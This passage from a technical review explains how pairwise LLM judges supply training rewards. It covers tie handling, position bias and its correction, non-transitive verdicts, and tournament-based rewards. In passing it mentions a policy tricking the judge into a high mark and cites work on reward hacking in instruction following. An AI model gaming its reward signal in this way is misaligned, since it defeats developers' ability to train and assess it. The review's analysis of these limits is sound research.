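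Shopee, an online retailer, also used a judge with three verdicts to train its CompassMax-V3-Thinking model. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a response gets a reward of 1 if it is judged better than or equal to the reference, and 0 if it is judged worse. The paper says this prevents "advantage flipping", in which small errors in a pointwise scorer put a response on the wrong side of the group's mean. A response judged at least as good as the reference gets the highest possible reward, so it can't fall below the mean. But the judge can still give the wrong verdict, so the errors that matter are now those on responses about as good as the reference.

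The designs differ most in how they treat a tie:

| Method | Reference response | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-RL | Stored | Above 0.5 | 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| BRPO | Random response from the group | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Storytelling model | Random response from the group | +1 | No tie verdict | −1 |
| UniCreative | Separate random opponent for each response | +2 | No tie verdict | −2 |
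| MiniMax-M1 | Stored | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| CompassMax | Stored | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The choice of numbers for a win and a loss makes little difference, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 1 and 0 therefore give the same advantages as +1 and −1. The reward for a tie, relative to those for a win and a loss, does affect the advantages. Suppose one response in a group of four wins, two tie and one loses. With MiniMax's rewards, GRPO would give the tied responses an advantage of 0. With Shopee's, it would give them +0.58, the same as the winner. BRPO gives them −1, the same as the loser.

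Shopee's choice makes sense for tasks such as extracting a brand name from a product listing, where the reference is close to an answer key and the goal is to match it. For a cover letter, the same choice gives no extra reward for doing better than the reference. Once every response in a group matches or beats the reference, all the rewards are 1, all the advantages are 0, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

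### What verdicts, probabilities and margins keep

A judge that gives two marks offers the developer a choice. The reward can be the verdict, the win probability or the margin between the marks. Suppose the judge gives the reference 6 in four comparisons, and the new responses get 8.5, 6.5, 6 and 4. If we convert margins to probabilities at the rate that turns 8 against 5 into 0.71, the possible rewards are:

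| Mark | Verdict, as in BRPO | Win probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | +1 | 0.68 | 2.5 |
| 6.5 | +1 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.35 | −2 |

The verdict depends only on whether the response's mark is higher or lower than the reference's. Responses marked 8.5 and 6.5 therefore earn the same reward, and the difference in reward between 6.5 and 6 is as large as between 8.5 and 4. This loses information, but it also limits the gain from tricking the judge, because a response that gets a 10 that way earns no more than one that wins by half a mark.

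The margin keeps the size of the difference, which helps only if the judge uses its scale consistently. The probability also keeps the size, and when the response and the reference are close, the two rewards are almost interchangeable. In this example, GRPO would turn the probabilities into advantages of 1.40, 0.17, −0.15 and −1.41, and the margins into 1.41, 0.16, −0.16 and −1.41.

Win probability and log-odds diverge when one response is much better than the other, because the logistic curve flattens. An increase in log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the win probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while an increase from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. Xu and colleagues consider this saturation useful because prompts on which the policy already beats the reference easily produce small advantages, so training concentrates on prompts where the two responses are closer in quality. They also derive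 an approximate upper limit on how far one update can move the policy, which decreases as the average squared advantage decreases.

Saturation reduces the weight of easy prompts only if the training algorithm keeps small differences in reward small. Pairwise-RL uses PPO, which does so in the form Xu and colleagues describe. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would enlarge these differences again, so a developer who wants the effect would need a variant without that division, such as Dr. GRPO.

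### Telling the judge which response is the reference

The judge's instructions can also affect the reward. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for a judge that compares the policy's responses with references from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The policy's response always comes first, as Response A, and is described as "a model-generated answer that may need improvement". The reference is Response B, described as "a high-quality reference answer".

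The labels are useful because the judge also writes a critique of Response A that the policy later uses to improve its answer. But they also signal which response is expected to be better before the judge has read either. The instructions partly compensate by explaining that A may win if, for example, it follows the user's request more closely or is safer. They also tell the judge to avoid position bias, but because the order is fixed, there is no second comparison with the responses swapped to cancel any bias that remains.

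If the labels make every response in a group slightly less likely to win, they may not change which responses get the higher rewards, but they can still remove useful information. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0. When two of eight responses win, training favors those two. If the labels lead the judge to reject them as well, all eight advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. Running the same judge with neutral labels would show how often this happens.

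Jia and colleagues give the two texts neutral labels, "response 1" and "response 2". Labeling the reference "high-quality" would usually be false in BRPO, because the reference is a random response from the same policy as the response being scored.

### How many comparisons training needs

A stored reference takes one judge call per response. A reference from the group takes one call fewer, because there is no need to compare it with itself. For the group sizes in these papers, the counts are:

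| Responses per prompt | One stored reference | One reference from the group | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 120 |

Reading each pair in both orders, as Pairwise-RL does, doubles these numbers, and so does taking two votes.

Huang and colleagues trained on 7,500 prompts and went through them twice, sampling eight responses per prompt each time. Comparing each response with a single reference for its prompt comes to about 120,000 judge calls, while comparing every pair of responses in each group of eight would take 420,000.

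BRPO's filter increases the number of judge calls for each prompt used in training, because the judge has to compare the responses before the algorithm can decide whether to drop the prompt. If the filter discards 44 per cent of prompts, as in the example of a consistent judge, the 15 calls become about 27 for each prompt that the policy learns from. That is still less than a quarter of the 120 calls needed to compare every pair of responses.

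The compute needed for each call also varies. Xu and colleagues' judge answers "yes" or "no", which takes one token. Jia and colleagues' judge writes out its criteria, a critique, weights for each criterion and a calculation of the marks, so one call can take more compute than several calls to a yes-or-no judge.

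## How much does the order of the two responses matter?

A pairwise judge reads two responses in sequence and may favour one because of its position in the input, a tendency called position bias. On the bread question, a judge that favours the first position may pick response A when A comes first, then pick B when the order is swapped. Some recent judges barely show this bias, while others pick the same position on most pairs in at least one task.

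### A constant added to the log-odds

The simplest model of position bias adds a constant, b, to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. Let d be the log-odds that an unbiased judge would give the new response over the reference. The biased judge's log-odds for the new response are then

d + b if it comes first, and d − b if it comes second.

A positive b favours the first slot and a negative b favours the second.

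Suppose d is 1, so the unbiased win probability is σ(1), or 0.73, and b is 2. The new response gets σ(3), or 0.95, when it comes first, and σ(−1), or 0.27, when it comes second. The verdict depends on the order whenever b is larger than d in absolute value, so order is most likely to change the verdict for close pairs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that, in practice, position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality.

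A single reading can't separate quality from position. A probability of 0.95 could come from d = 1 and b = 2, or from d = 3 and b = 0. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that two readings are enough under this model. Half the sum of the two log-odds is d, and half their difference is b. Here the log-odds are 3 and −1, so d = 1 and b = 2.

### Judging both orders

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, as Pairwise-RL does. Identical responses then get exactly 0.5, because the order bias b gives σ(b) in one order and σ(−b) in the other, and these add up to 1. Pairwise-RL's judge may also be biased towards answering "yes", but if "yes" always favours the response that the question names first, this bias is part of b and cancels too.

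For responses that differ, the average is too close to 0.5. With b = 2:

| True log-odds d | Unbiased probability | New response first | New response second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The general formula for the average is

0.5 + sinh(d) / (2 (cosh(d) + cosh(b))),

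where sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. Without bias cosh(b) is 1, and any bias makes it larger, which shrinks the second term. The average still rises with d, so it ranks responses to the same prompt correctly as long as b stays the same. But it becomes insensitive to small differences. Near a tie, a small improvement in the new response moves the average only 42 per cent as far as it should when b is 2, and 7 per cent as far when b is 4.

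Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities solves this. The mean of 3 and −1 is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, the unbiased value. The method works even if b differs from pair to pair, as long as swapping the responses reverses its effect. It requires a judge that returns probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because log-odds can't be computed from a bare verdict and are infinite when the probability is exactly 1.

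Averaging the log-odds also depends on the assumed model of position bias being right. Suppose a judge ignores the text and picks the first response half the time, and otherwise gives the unbiased probability of 0.73. Its probability for a response is then 0.87 when that response comes first and 0.37 when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.66, which is closer to 0.73 than the 0.62 from averaging the probabilities, but still too low.

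Judging each pair once in a random order, as AlpacaEval does, takes fewer judge calls. The expected result is still 0.61, but a single judgment gives either 0.95 or 0.27. Over AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, this variation mostly averages out. If every prompt were like the example, the random order would add a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points to the win rate. A training reward for a single response isn't averaged over many prompts, so the order could affect it more than the quality of the writing does.

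*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared judging both orders with judging one random order, using two OpenAI models as judges. With GPT-4-Turbo, judging both orders produced 17 to 44 per cent fewer non-transitive verdicts. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it produced slightly more, because many of the averaged preferences were near 0.5. The formula predicts such averages when b is large.

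### When the reference always has the same slot

Some training set-ups keep the order fixed, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, which always puts the policy's response first. If the judge favours the policy's position, every new response gets σ(d + b), as if the reference's score were lower by b. If the judge favours the reference's position, the effect is the same as using a stronger reference.

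On a benchmark, this distorts the win rate. If b = 2 and the new response always comes first, a model as good as the baseline would win 88 per cent of the time.

In GRPO, it might seem that subtracting the group's mean reward would remove the bias, since b is the same for every response in the group. It would if the reward were the log-odds. But the win probability passes through the logistic curve first, and b determines which part of the curve the group lands on. Take four responses with true log-odds of −1, 0, 1 and 2 against the reference. GRPO's advantages are:

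| True log-odds | No bias | New response favoured by 2 | Reference favoured by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.41 | −1.60 | −1.08 |
| 0 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.66 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 1.54 |

The order doesn't change how the new responses rank against each other, but it changes which of them training affects most. Training mainly discourages the worst one when the judge favours the new responses, and mainly encourages the best one when the judge favours the reference.

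Rewards based on verdicts can lose more information. If a judge returns only a win or a loss and favours the new response by 2, all four responses win, and their equal rewards give GRPO no training signal.

A fixed order would also undermine BRPO's argument that its advantages average zero. If the new response always came first and the judge picked the first response 60 per cent of the time, the average advantage would be +0.2, even with no ties.

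### How biased are the judges?

Jia and colleagues measured that 60 per cent when they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to write sample judgements for training their own judge. They showed it each pair of responses in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have favoured each position equally often. Claude gave the first response the higher mark about 60 per cent of the time.

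The judges that Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested are older still, from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. For each AlpacaEval instruction, they compared the responses of three models in pairs and checked whether each preference stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one preference changed for over 96 per cent of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, the share was far smaller. The 96 per cent figure overstates how often a single comparison flips, because each instruction has three comparisons. If flips were independent, a rate of about 66 per cent per comparison would produce it.

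In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench, a set of chat responses with expert preferences, and showed every pair in both orders. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that went to the response shown first. A value of 0.083 therefore means that the response shown first won either 58.3 or 41.7 per cent of the time.

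| Judge | Released | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 |

Newer models are not reliably less biased. GPT-5.4, the newest of these eight, had about 40 times the bias of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was a year older. However, Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, so these models may be less biased in normal use.

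Among the 16 judges in this test, the median rate at which swapping the two responses changed the verdict was 9 per cent on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on the harder JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 12.7 to 38 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. This fits the log-odds model, because both judges agreed with about 96 per cent of JudgeBench's labels, so most of its pairs were probably not close for them.

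Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges, yet its test–retest reliability, which measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are when a test is repeated, was 0.992. A developer who samples several verdicts in one order and takes the majority would reduce the random noise but not the bias b.

Bias can also depend heavily on the task. Zhang, Meng and colleagues estimated it for three judges on SummEval, a dataset of article summaries. Converted to the b used here, their estimates are about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where a negative value favours the second slot. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on only one. With a bias this large, averaging the probabilities from the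 two orders would turn a true probability of 0.73 into 0.51.

The same model looked only mildly biased on MT-Bench. The two studies used different instructions and different texts, so it isn't clear which made the difference. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary on SummEval, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first response in the majority of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

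An estimate of b near zero can hide order effects in both directions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict with the order on 142 SummEval pairs. It chose whichever response came first on 38 of them and whichever came second on 68, and the other 36 changed in less systematic ways. The opposing preferences partly cancel in the average, but each can still affect the reward for an individual response.

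### Training a judge to ignore order

The most direct remedy is to train the judge on every pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues did this in Pairwise-RL, putting both versions in the same training batch. Suppose a person preferred the new response in the example with d = 1. The ordinary loss, averaged over the two orders, is 0.68 for a judge with b = 2 and 0.31 for a judge with no bias. Training therefore pushes b towards zero without any extra rule.

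They also add a consistency loss, the squared difference between the win probabilities from the two orders. For the biased judge this is (0.95 − 0.27)², or about 0.47. Its weight of 0.1 reduces it to 0.047, so most of the total loss in this example comes from the ordinary loss. The consistency loss couldn't replace the ordinary loss, because a judge that always answered 0.5 would have a consistency loss of zero.

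Response order still had some effect on the trained judge. Its accuracy on unfamiliar prompts was about four points higher in one order than in the other. On familiar data, combining the two orders raised accuracy, which could not happen if the judge always gave the same verdict in both. Xu and colleagues did not train a version without the consistency loss, so the effect of that loss alone is unknown.

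Jia and colleagues found that training a judge on balanced examples may not prevent order bias. From Claude's sample judgements, they kept 500 pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders. Including both orders gave 1,000 examples, in which the first and second responses each won exactly half the time. The judge trained on them favoured the second response, whereas Claude had favoured the first.

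The reinforcement learning that followed largely corrected this bias. It rewarded correct verdicts on balanced pairs, and the share of verdicts for the first response moved towards 50 per cent. The share still varied from batch to batch, so the training also weighted correct verdicts by how often the judge was currently picking each response. If the judge picks the second response in 60 of 100 comparisons, a correct verdict for the first response counts 1.2 times as much as usual, and a correct verdict for the second counts 0.8 times as much.

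The average reached about 50 per cent without this weighting, but the variation between batches shrank only when the weighting was used. Neither result shows that individual verdicts stopped depending on order. A judge could wrongly favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others and still pick each slot half the time.

### Reasoning and rewards for consistency

Letting the judge reason before it answers also reduces the effect of order. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on a sample from RewardBench, with and without its reasoning mode. With reasoning, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the two responses were swapped rose from 83.4 to 91.3 per cent. Most of the improvement came from pairs that test reasoning, such as maths and code, where consistency rose from 76.4 to 96.4 per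 cent. On ordinary chat, it was 95.3 per cent in both modes. Reasoning seems to help most when there is an error to find, so it may help less with creative writing.

Developers can also reward consistency directly. The survey on reward modelling describes a 2025 method by Whitehouse and colleagues that rewards a judge both for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares J1, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with this method, with EvalPlanner, another judge built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It counts a JudgeBench verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders. By this measure, J1 scored 42.0 per cent and EvalPlanner scored 30.2 per cent. The two judges differ in more than this reward, so the gap is only weak evidence that the reward helps.

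ConsistRM trains a judge without human labels, using a reward based on whether a verdict agrees with the judge's other samples and with its verdicts from earlier in training. The reward doesn't involve swapping the responses. A judge that always picked the response shown first would agree with itself perfectly, so one might expect the method to reinforce position bias.

The method reduced the bias. Liang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge on RewardBench and JudgeBench, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. Its average both-orders score rose from 59.9 to 65.2 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning on labelled data.

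The RewardBench results suggest that the both-orders score rose partly because the judge's verdicts depended less on the order of the responses, not just because the judge became more accurate. Accuracy under the standard test rose by only 1.7 points, from 78.6 to 80.3 per cent, while the both-orders score rose by 4.5, from 69.7 to 74.2. If the standard figure is close to the average over the two orders, the share of pairs that the judge got right in only one order fell from about 18 to 12 per cent. With ordinary reinforcement learning, that share was still about 17 per cent.

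### Counting split verdicts as ties

Developers who can't retrain a judge can still run it in both orders and count a win or a loss only when both give the same winner. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to compare responses from two training methods. They counted every other result as a tie, worth half a win. Their own method had 1,065 wins, 213 ties and 222 losses, for a win rate of 78.1 per cent. The ties include pairs that the judge called equal, so the order changed the winner on at most 14.2 per cent of pairs.

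This is different from offering the judge a tie as a third answer. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues tried that, position bias increased.

The rule hides small differences between responses. If a judge follows the log-odds model and always names the response with the higher log-odds, every pair in which d is smaller than b becomes a tie, whichever response is better. In training, all responses that close to the reference get the same reward. This may be acceptable for a judge like GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave a clear winner on 86 per cent of pairs. On SummEval, the rule would turn at least 795 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons into ties.

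## If a response beats the reference, is it better than other responses?

When a judge compares each of eight responses with the same reference response, the results rank all eight, even though the judge never compares any two of them with each other. If response A beats the reference with probability 0.7 and response B with probability 0.6, a training algorithm treats A as better than B. The judge might still prefer B if it compared the two directly.

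Ranking responses by comparing each with a reference depends on transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Transitivity is enough to rank A above B when A beats the reference and the reference beats B, but not when both beat the reference, which becomes common as a policy improves. Ranking A first then requires a stronger assumption, such as the Bradley–Terry rule that the log-odds of A beating B equal the log-odds of A beating the reference plus the log-odds of the reference beating B.

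### Cycles and milder failures

The assumption can fail in several ways, some worse than others:

| Case | A over reference | B over reference | A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds add | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Right order, wrong size | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wrong order, no cycle | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cycle | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the second row, comparing A and B with the reference puts them in the right order but understates the gap between them. In the third, the judge's verdicts fit a single ranking, with B first, A second and the reference last, but A is more likely than B to beat the reference. In the last row, A beats the reference, the reference beats B, and B beats A, so the verdicts form a cycle and no ranking fits them. A test that counts only cycles would miss the third row, which misleads training just as much as the last.

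### How often do judges contradict themselves?

Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They chose four sets of three models, with similar abilities in some sets and very different abilities in others. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each compare every pair of responses twice in each order, then averaged the results.

Their first metric is the percentage of instructions on which the three preferences contradict each other. They treat any win probability from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie, so contradictions include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. They also ran the test without this band, and almost all the remaining contradictions were true cycles. For their second metric, they predict each win probability from the other two, assuming that log-odds add, and measure how far the actual value is from the prediction,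 so a judge whose log-odds add exactly would score 0.

| Judge and models | Contradictions, with ties | Contradictions, without ties | Deviation from additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, all far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best two close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, worst two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, all four sets | 21–23% | 0.2–2.0% | 0.26–0.27 |

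The figures that include ties overstate the problem. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.52. If log-odds add, A beats C with probability 0.54. When 0.52 falls inside the tie band and 0.54 falls outside it, the result is two ties and a win, which counts as a contradiction even though the judge is consistent. *TrustJudge* (2025) avoids this by treating cycles and contradictions among ties as separate errors.

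True cycles were rare by comparison. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce one on 25 per cent of instructions. But GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few cycles despite being a poor judge. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases decided its results once averaging had cancelled its position bias. A judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

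Results for newer judges vary widely. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays, and found a cycle rate of 0.0 per cent for every judge. Almost all the contradictions involved ties, which were pairs where the winner changed with the order of presentation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates on long answers to questions of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

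Part of the difference may arise because *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out some cases that can't form a cycle, such as when B beats both A and C, which raises the share of cycles among the rest. Answers to the same question may also be closer in quality than essays drawn at random from a whole grade.

### What causes the contradictions?

Closeness in quality is one cause of contradictions, as the GPT-4-Turbo results show, and position bias is another. For the three models closest in quality, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences all stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped on 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of those 217 had a contradiction, compared with 67 of the other 588.

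Xu, Ruis and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, because some contradictions remain when the order of the responses is swapped. In this set of models, the evidence for other causes comes from a single instruction. The contrast may also exaggerate the effect of position bias, since pairs of responses close in quality are more likely both to change with the order and to form a cycle.

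Having GPT-4-Turbo judge each pair of responses in both orders reduced its contradictions by up to 44 per cent. The reduction was smallest, at 17 per cent, for the set of the three closest models.

Asking the judge to reason before answering increased the number of instructions with a contradiction from 68 to 153 and the number with a true cycle from 23 to 47, although it also made the judge less sensitive to order. This may be because a judge is nearly certain of its verdict after writing an argument for it. If it argues for a different response in each order, the average is close to 0.5, and chance decides whether it falls above or below. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria instead reduced the number of instructions with a contradiction only slightly, from 68 to 64.

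### How the baseline changes a ranking

Benchmarks average over many prompts, which hides most of these contradictions. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared all 20 models with each other, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found no cycles among the average win rates. When the judge read each pair of responses once, in a random order, instead of four times, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

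The milder failure remained even with four readings. GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. If log-odds added, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Claude 3 Opus would also be 0.68, but it was 0.72.

This gap doesn't prove that the judge was inconsistent, because averaging can create it. Suppose a benchmark has two prompts, and the log-odds add exactly on each:

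| Comparison | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| A over C | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The averages match the published ones, although this judge is perfectly consistent. A and B tie when B is the baseline, but A scores higher than B when C is the baseline.

Averaging can even produce a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three policies. The first is equally likely to produce a response of quality 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The higher-quality response always wins, yet the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings.

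The choice of baseline affects how models rank. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked their 20 models 20 times, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only four models had the same rank every time. On average, any two of the rankings put 61 per cent of the models in the same position. These figures count a move of one place the same as a move of ten, so they don't measure how far models move.

### A cycle made by consistent readers

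Cycles can also come from disagreement between people who are each perfectly consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three readers and three responses to one prompt:

- Reader 1 prefers C to A, and A to B.
- Reader 2 prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Reader 3 prefers A to B, and B to C.

Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge that correctly predicts the choice of a random reader would therefore give each of these preferences a probability of 2/3. More training data wouldn't remove the cycle, because the judge's predictions are already correct.

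*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to a single language model. If a model sometimes ranks by one set of priorities and sometimes by another, its combined choices can form a cycle even though each set of priorities gives a consistent order.

Now suppose a developer trains a policy on this prompt, with the win probability as the reward. The best response depends entirely on the reference:

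| Reference | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | C |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | A |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | B |

With a small KL penalty, like the one in Pairwise-RL, training would push the policy to write the response that does best against the reference almost every time. If the reference is A, the policy learns to write C. If the developer then makes C the new reference, the policy learns B, and if B becomes the reference, it learns A. Each round looks like progress because the new policy beats the last reference two times in three, but the third round returns the policy to A, the first reference.

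Drawing the reference from the policy's own responses, as BRPO does, doesn't solve this. If the policy writes A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each, the average win probabilities are 0.50 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.57 for C, so training makes C more common. Once C is common enough, B has the advantage, and once B is common enough, A does, so the policy can keep cycling among the three without settling.

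### Using several references

The simplest way to address this problem is to compare each new response with several references and average the win probabilities, though three references take three times as many judge calls as one. In the example, using A, B and C as references gives every response an average of 0.5, so an arbitrary choice of reference no longer makes the policy favour one of them.

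In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this average is the Borda score, named after a voting rule. They also explain that a Bradley–Terry scorer with unlimited data and no limits on its scores would rank responses in the same order, if its training comparisons used the same mix of responses. Averaging over many references therefore moves a developer back towards the ranking a pointwise scorer would learn.

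Borda scores depend on which references are in the set. If a near-copy of A is added to A, B and C, the averages become 0.50 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.54 for C. C now has the highest average because it beats A, which is in effect counted twice. A language model often produces the same answer in several wordings, so a set of sampled references could easily have this problem.

### Tournaments between models

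A round-robin tournament compares every model with every other and has no baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ran one with their 20 models and ranked them by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They then compared this ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena, using the Kendall correlation. This is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

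With a correction for response length, the correlation was 82.1 per cent for the usual AlpacaEval baseline and 86.3 per cent for the tournament. This means that, of the 190 pairs formed by the twenty models, the baseline put 17 in the wrong order and the tournament put 13. Without the length correction, the baseline put 35 in the wrong order and the tournament put 30.

These improvements are small for ten times as many comparisons. If the judge reads each pair of responses four times, the tournament takes about 612,000 judge calls, while comparing 19 models with the twentieth would take about 61,000. Some of the improvement may come from the extra data, which reduces random error whether or not the judge is transitive.

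Xu, Ruis and colleagues reduce the number of matches with Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). A new model's first opponent is chosen at random. After each match, the algorithm updates the ratings and picks the remaining opponent whose rating is closest to the new model's. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes five matches per new model instead of 19, and the final rankings agree with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as those from a full round robin.

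### Tournaments as training rewards

Training can also use tournaments among the policy's responses to one prompt. In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes four responses and judges them itself. It compares each of the six pairs four times, swapping the order of the two responses in half of the comparisons. A response's reward is based on its share of wins.

If three of the responses form a cycle and do equally well against the fourth, they get equal rewards, so training doesn't favour one over another. The method raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Qwen3-8B from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent. But it also trains the judge to agree with the overall ranking and adjusts the rewards for length, so the gain can't be attributed to tournaments alone.

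Comparing every pair of responses takes much more computation as groups grow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, tried several designs that need less computation for training agents that plan trips and write research reports. One design compares every response with an anchor, which the policy writes by choosing the most probable token at each step. They found that this design measures how far each response beats the anchor but misses small differences between the other responses.

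Their preferred design uses the comparisons with the anchor only to seed a knockout tournament, which pairs the highest seed with the lowest. Seeding makes two excellent responses less likely to meet in the first round. They report that the resulting rewards are nearly as accurate as those from comparing every pair.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, repeat a knockout several times with a random draw. Each win earns a point, and the total determines the reward. For eight responses, the designs compare as follows, assuming that three of the responses form a cycle and otherwise do equally well:

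| Design | Comparisons | Effect of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One stored reference | 8 | The reference decides which of the three wins |
| Every pair | 28 | The three tie |
| One random knockout | 7 | The draw decides |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | The seeding decides |
| Three random knockouts | 21 | The draws partly average out |

A knockout tournament needs few comparisons because it assumes that if response A beats B and B beats C, then A would also beat C. It therefore relies on transitivity too, and it always produces a winner, even when no response is the best.

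Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards and tested it on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports. After one pass through the training data, the model scored 52.3 with three knockouts, which took 68 hours, and 46.3 with comparisons of every pair, which took 89 hours. With pointwise rewards, which took 11 hours, it averaged 39.0.

The scores were erratic. Four knockouts scored six points lower than three after the first pass (46.3), but seven points higher after the second (55.0). Most of the results come from a single training run, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The best pointwise method also matched the comparison of every pair after the second pass (50.7 against 50.6). Yang and colleagues didn't test a single shared reference, so their results don't show how much a tournament improves on one.

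### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues change the goal of training. In their method, Nash learning from human feedback, the aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Formally, training seeks the policy π that maximises its win probability against its worst opponent:

π\* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

If one response beats all others, the solution is to always write that response. In the three-way cycle, the solution is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. Any opponent then wins exactly half of its comparisons, whereas a policy that always wrote A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always wrote C.

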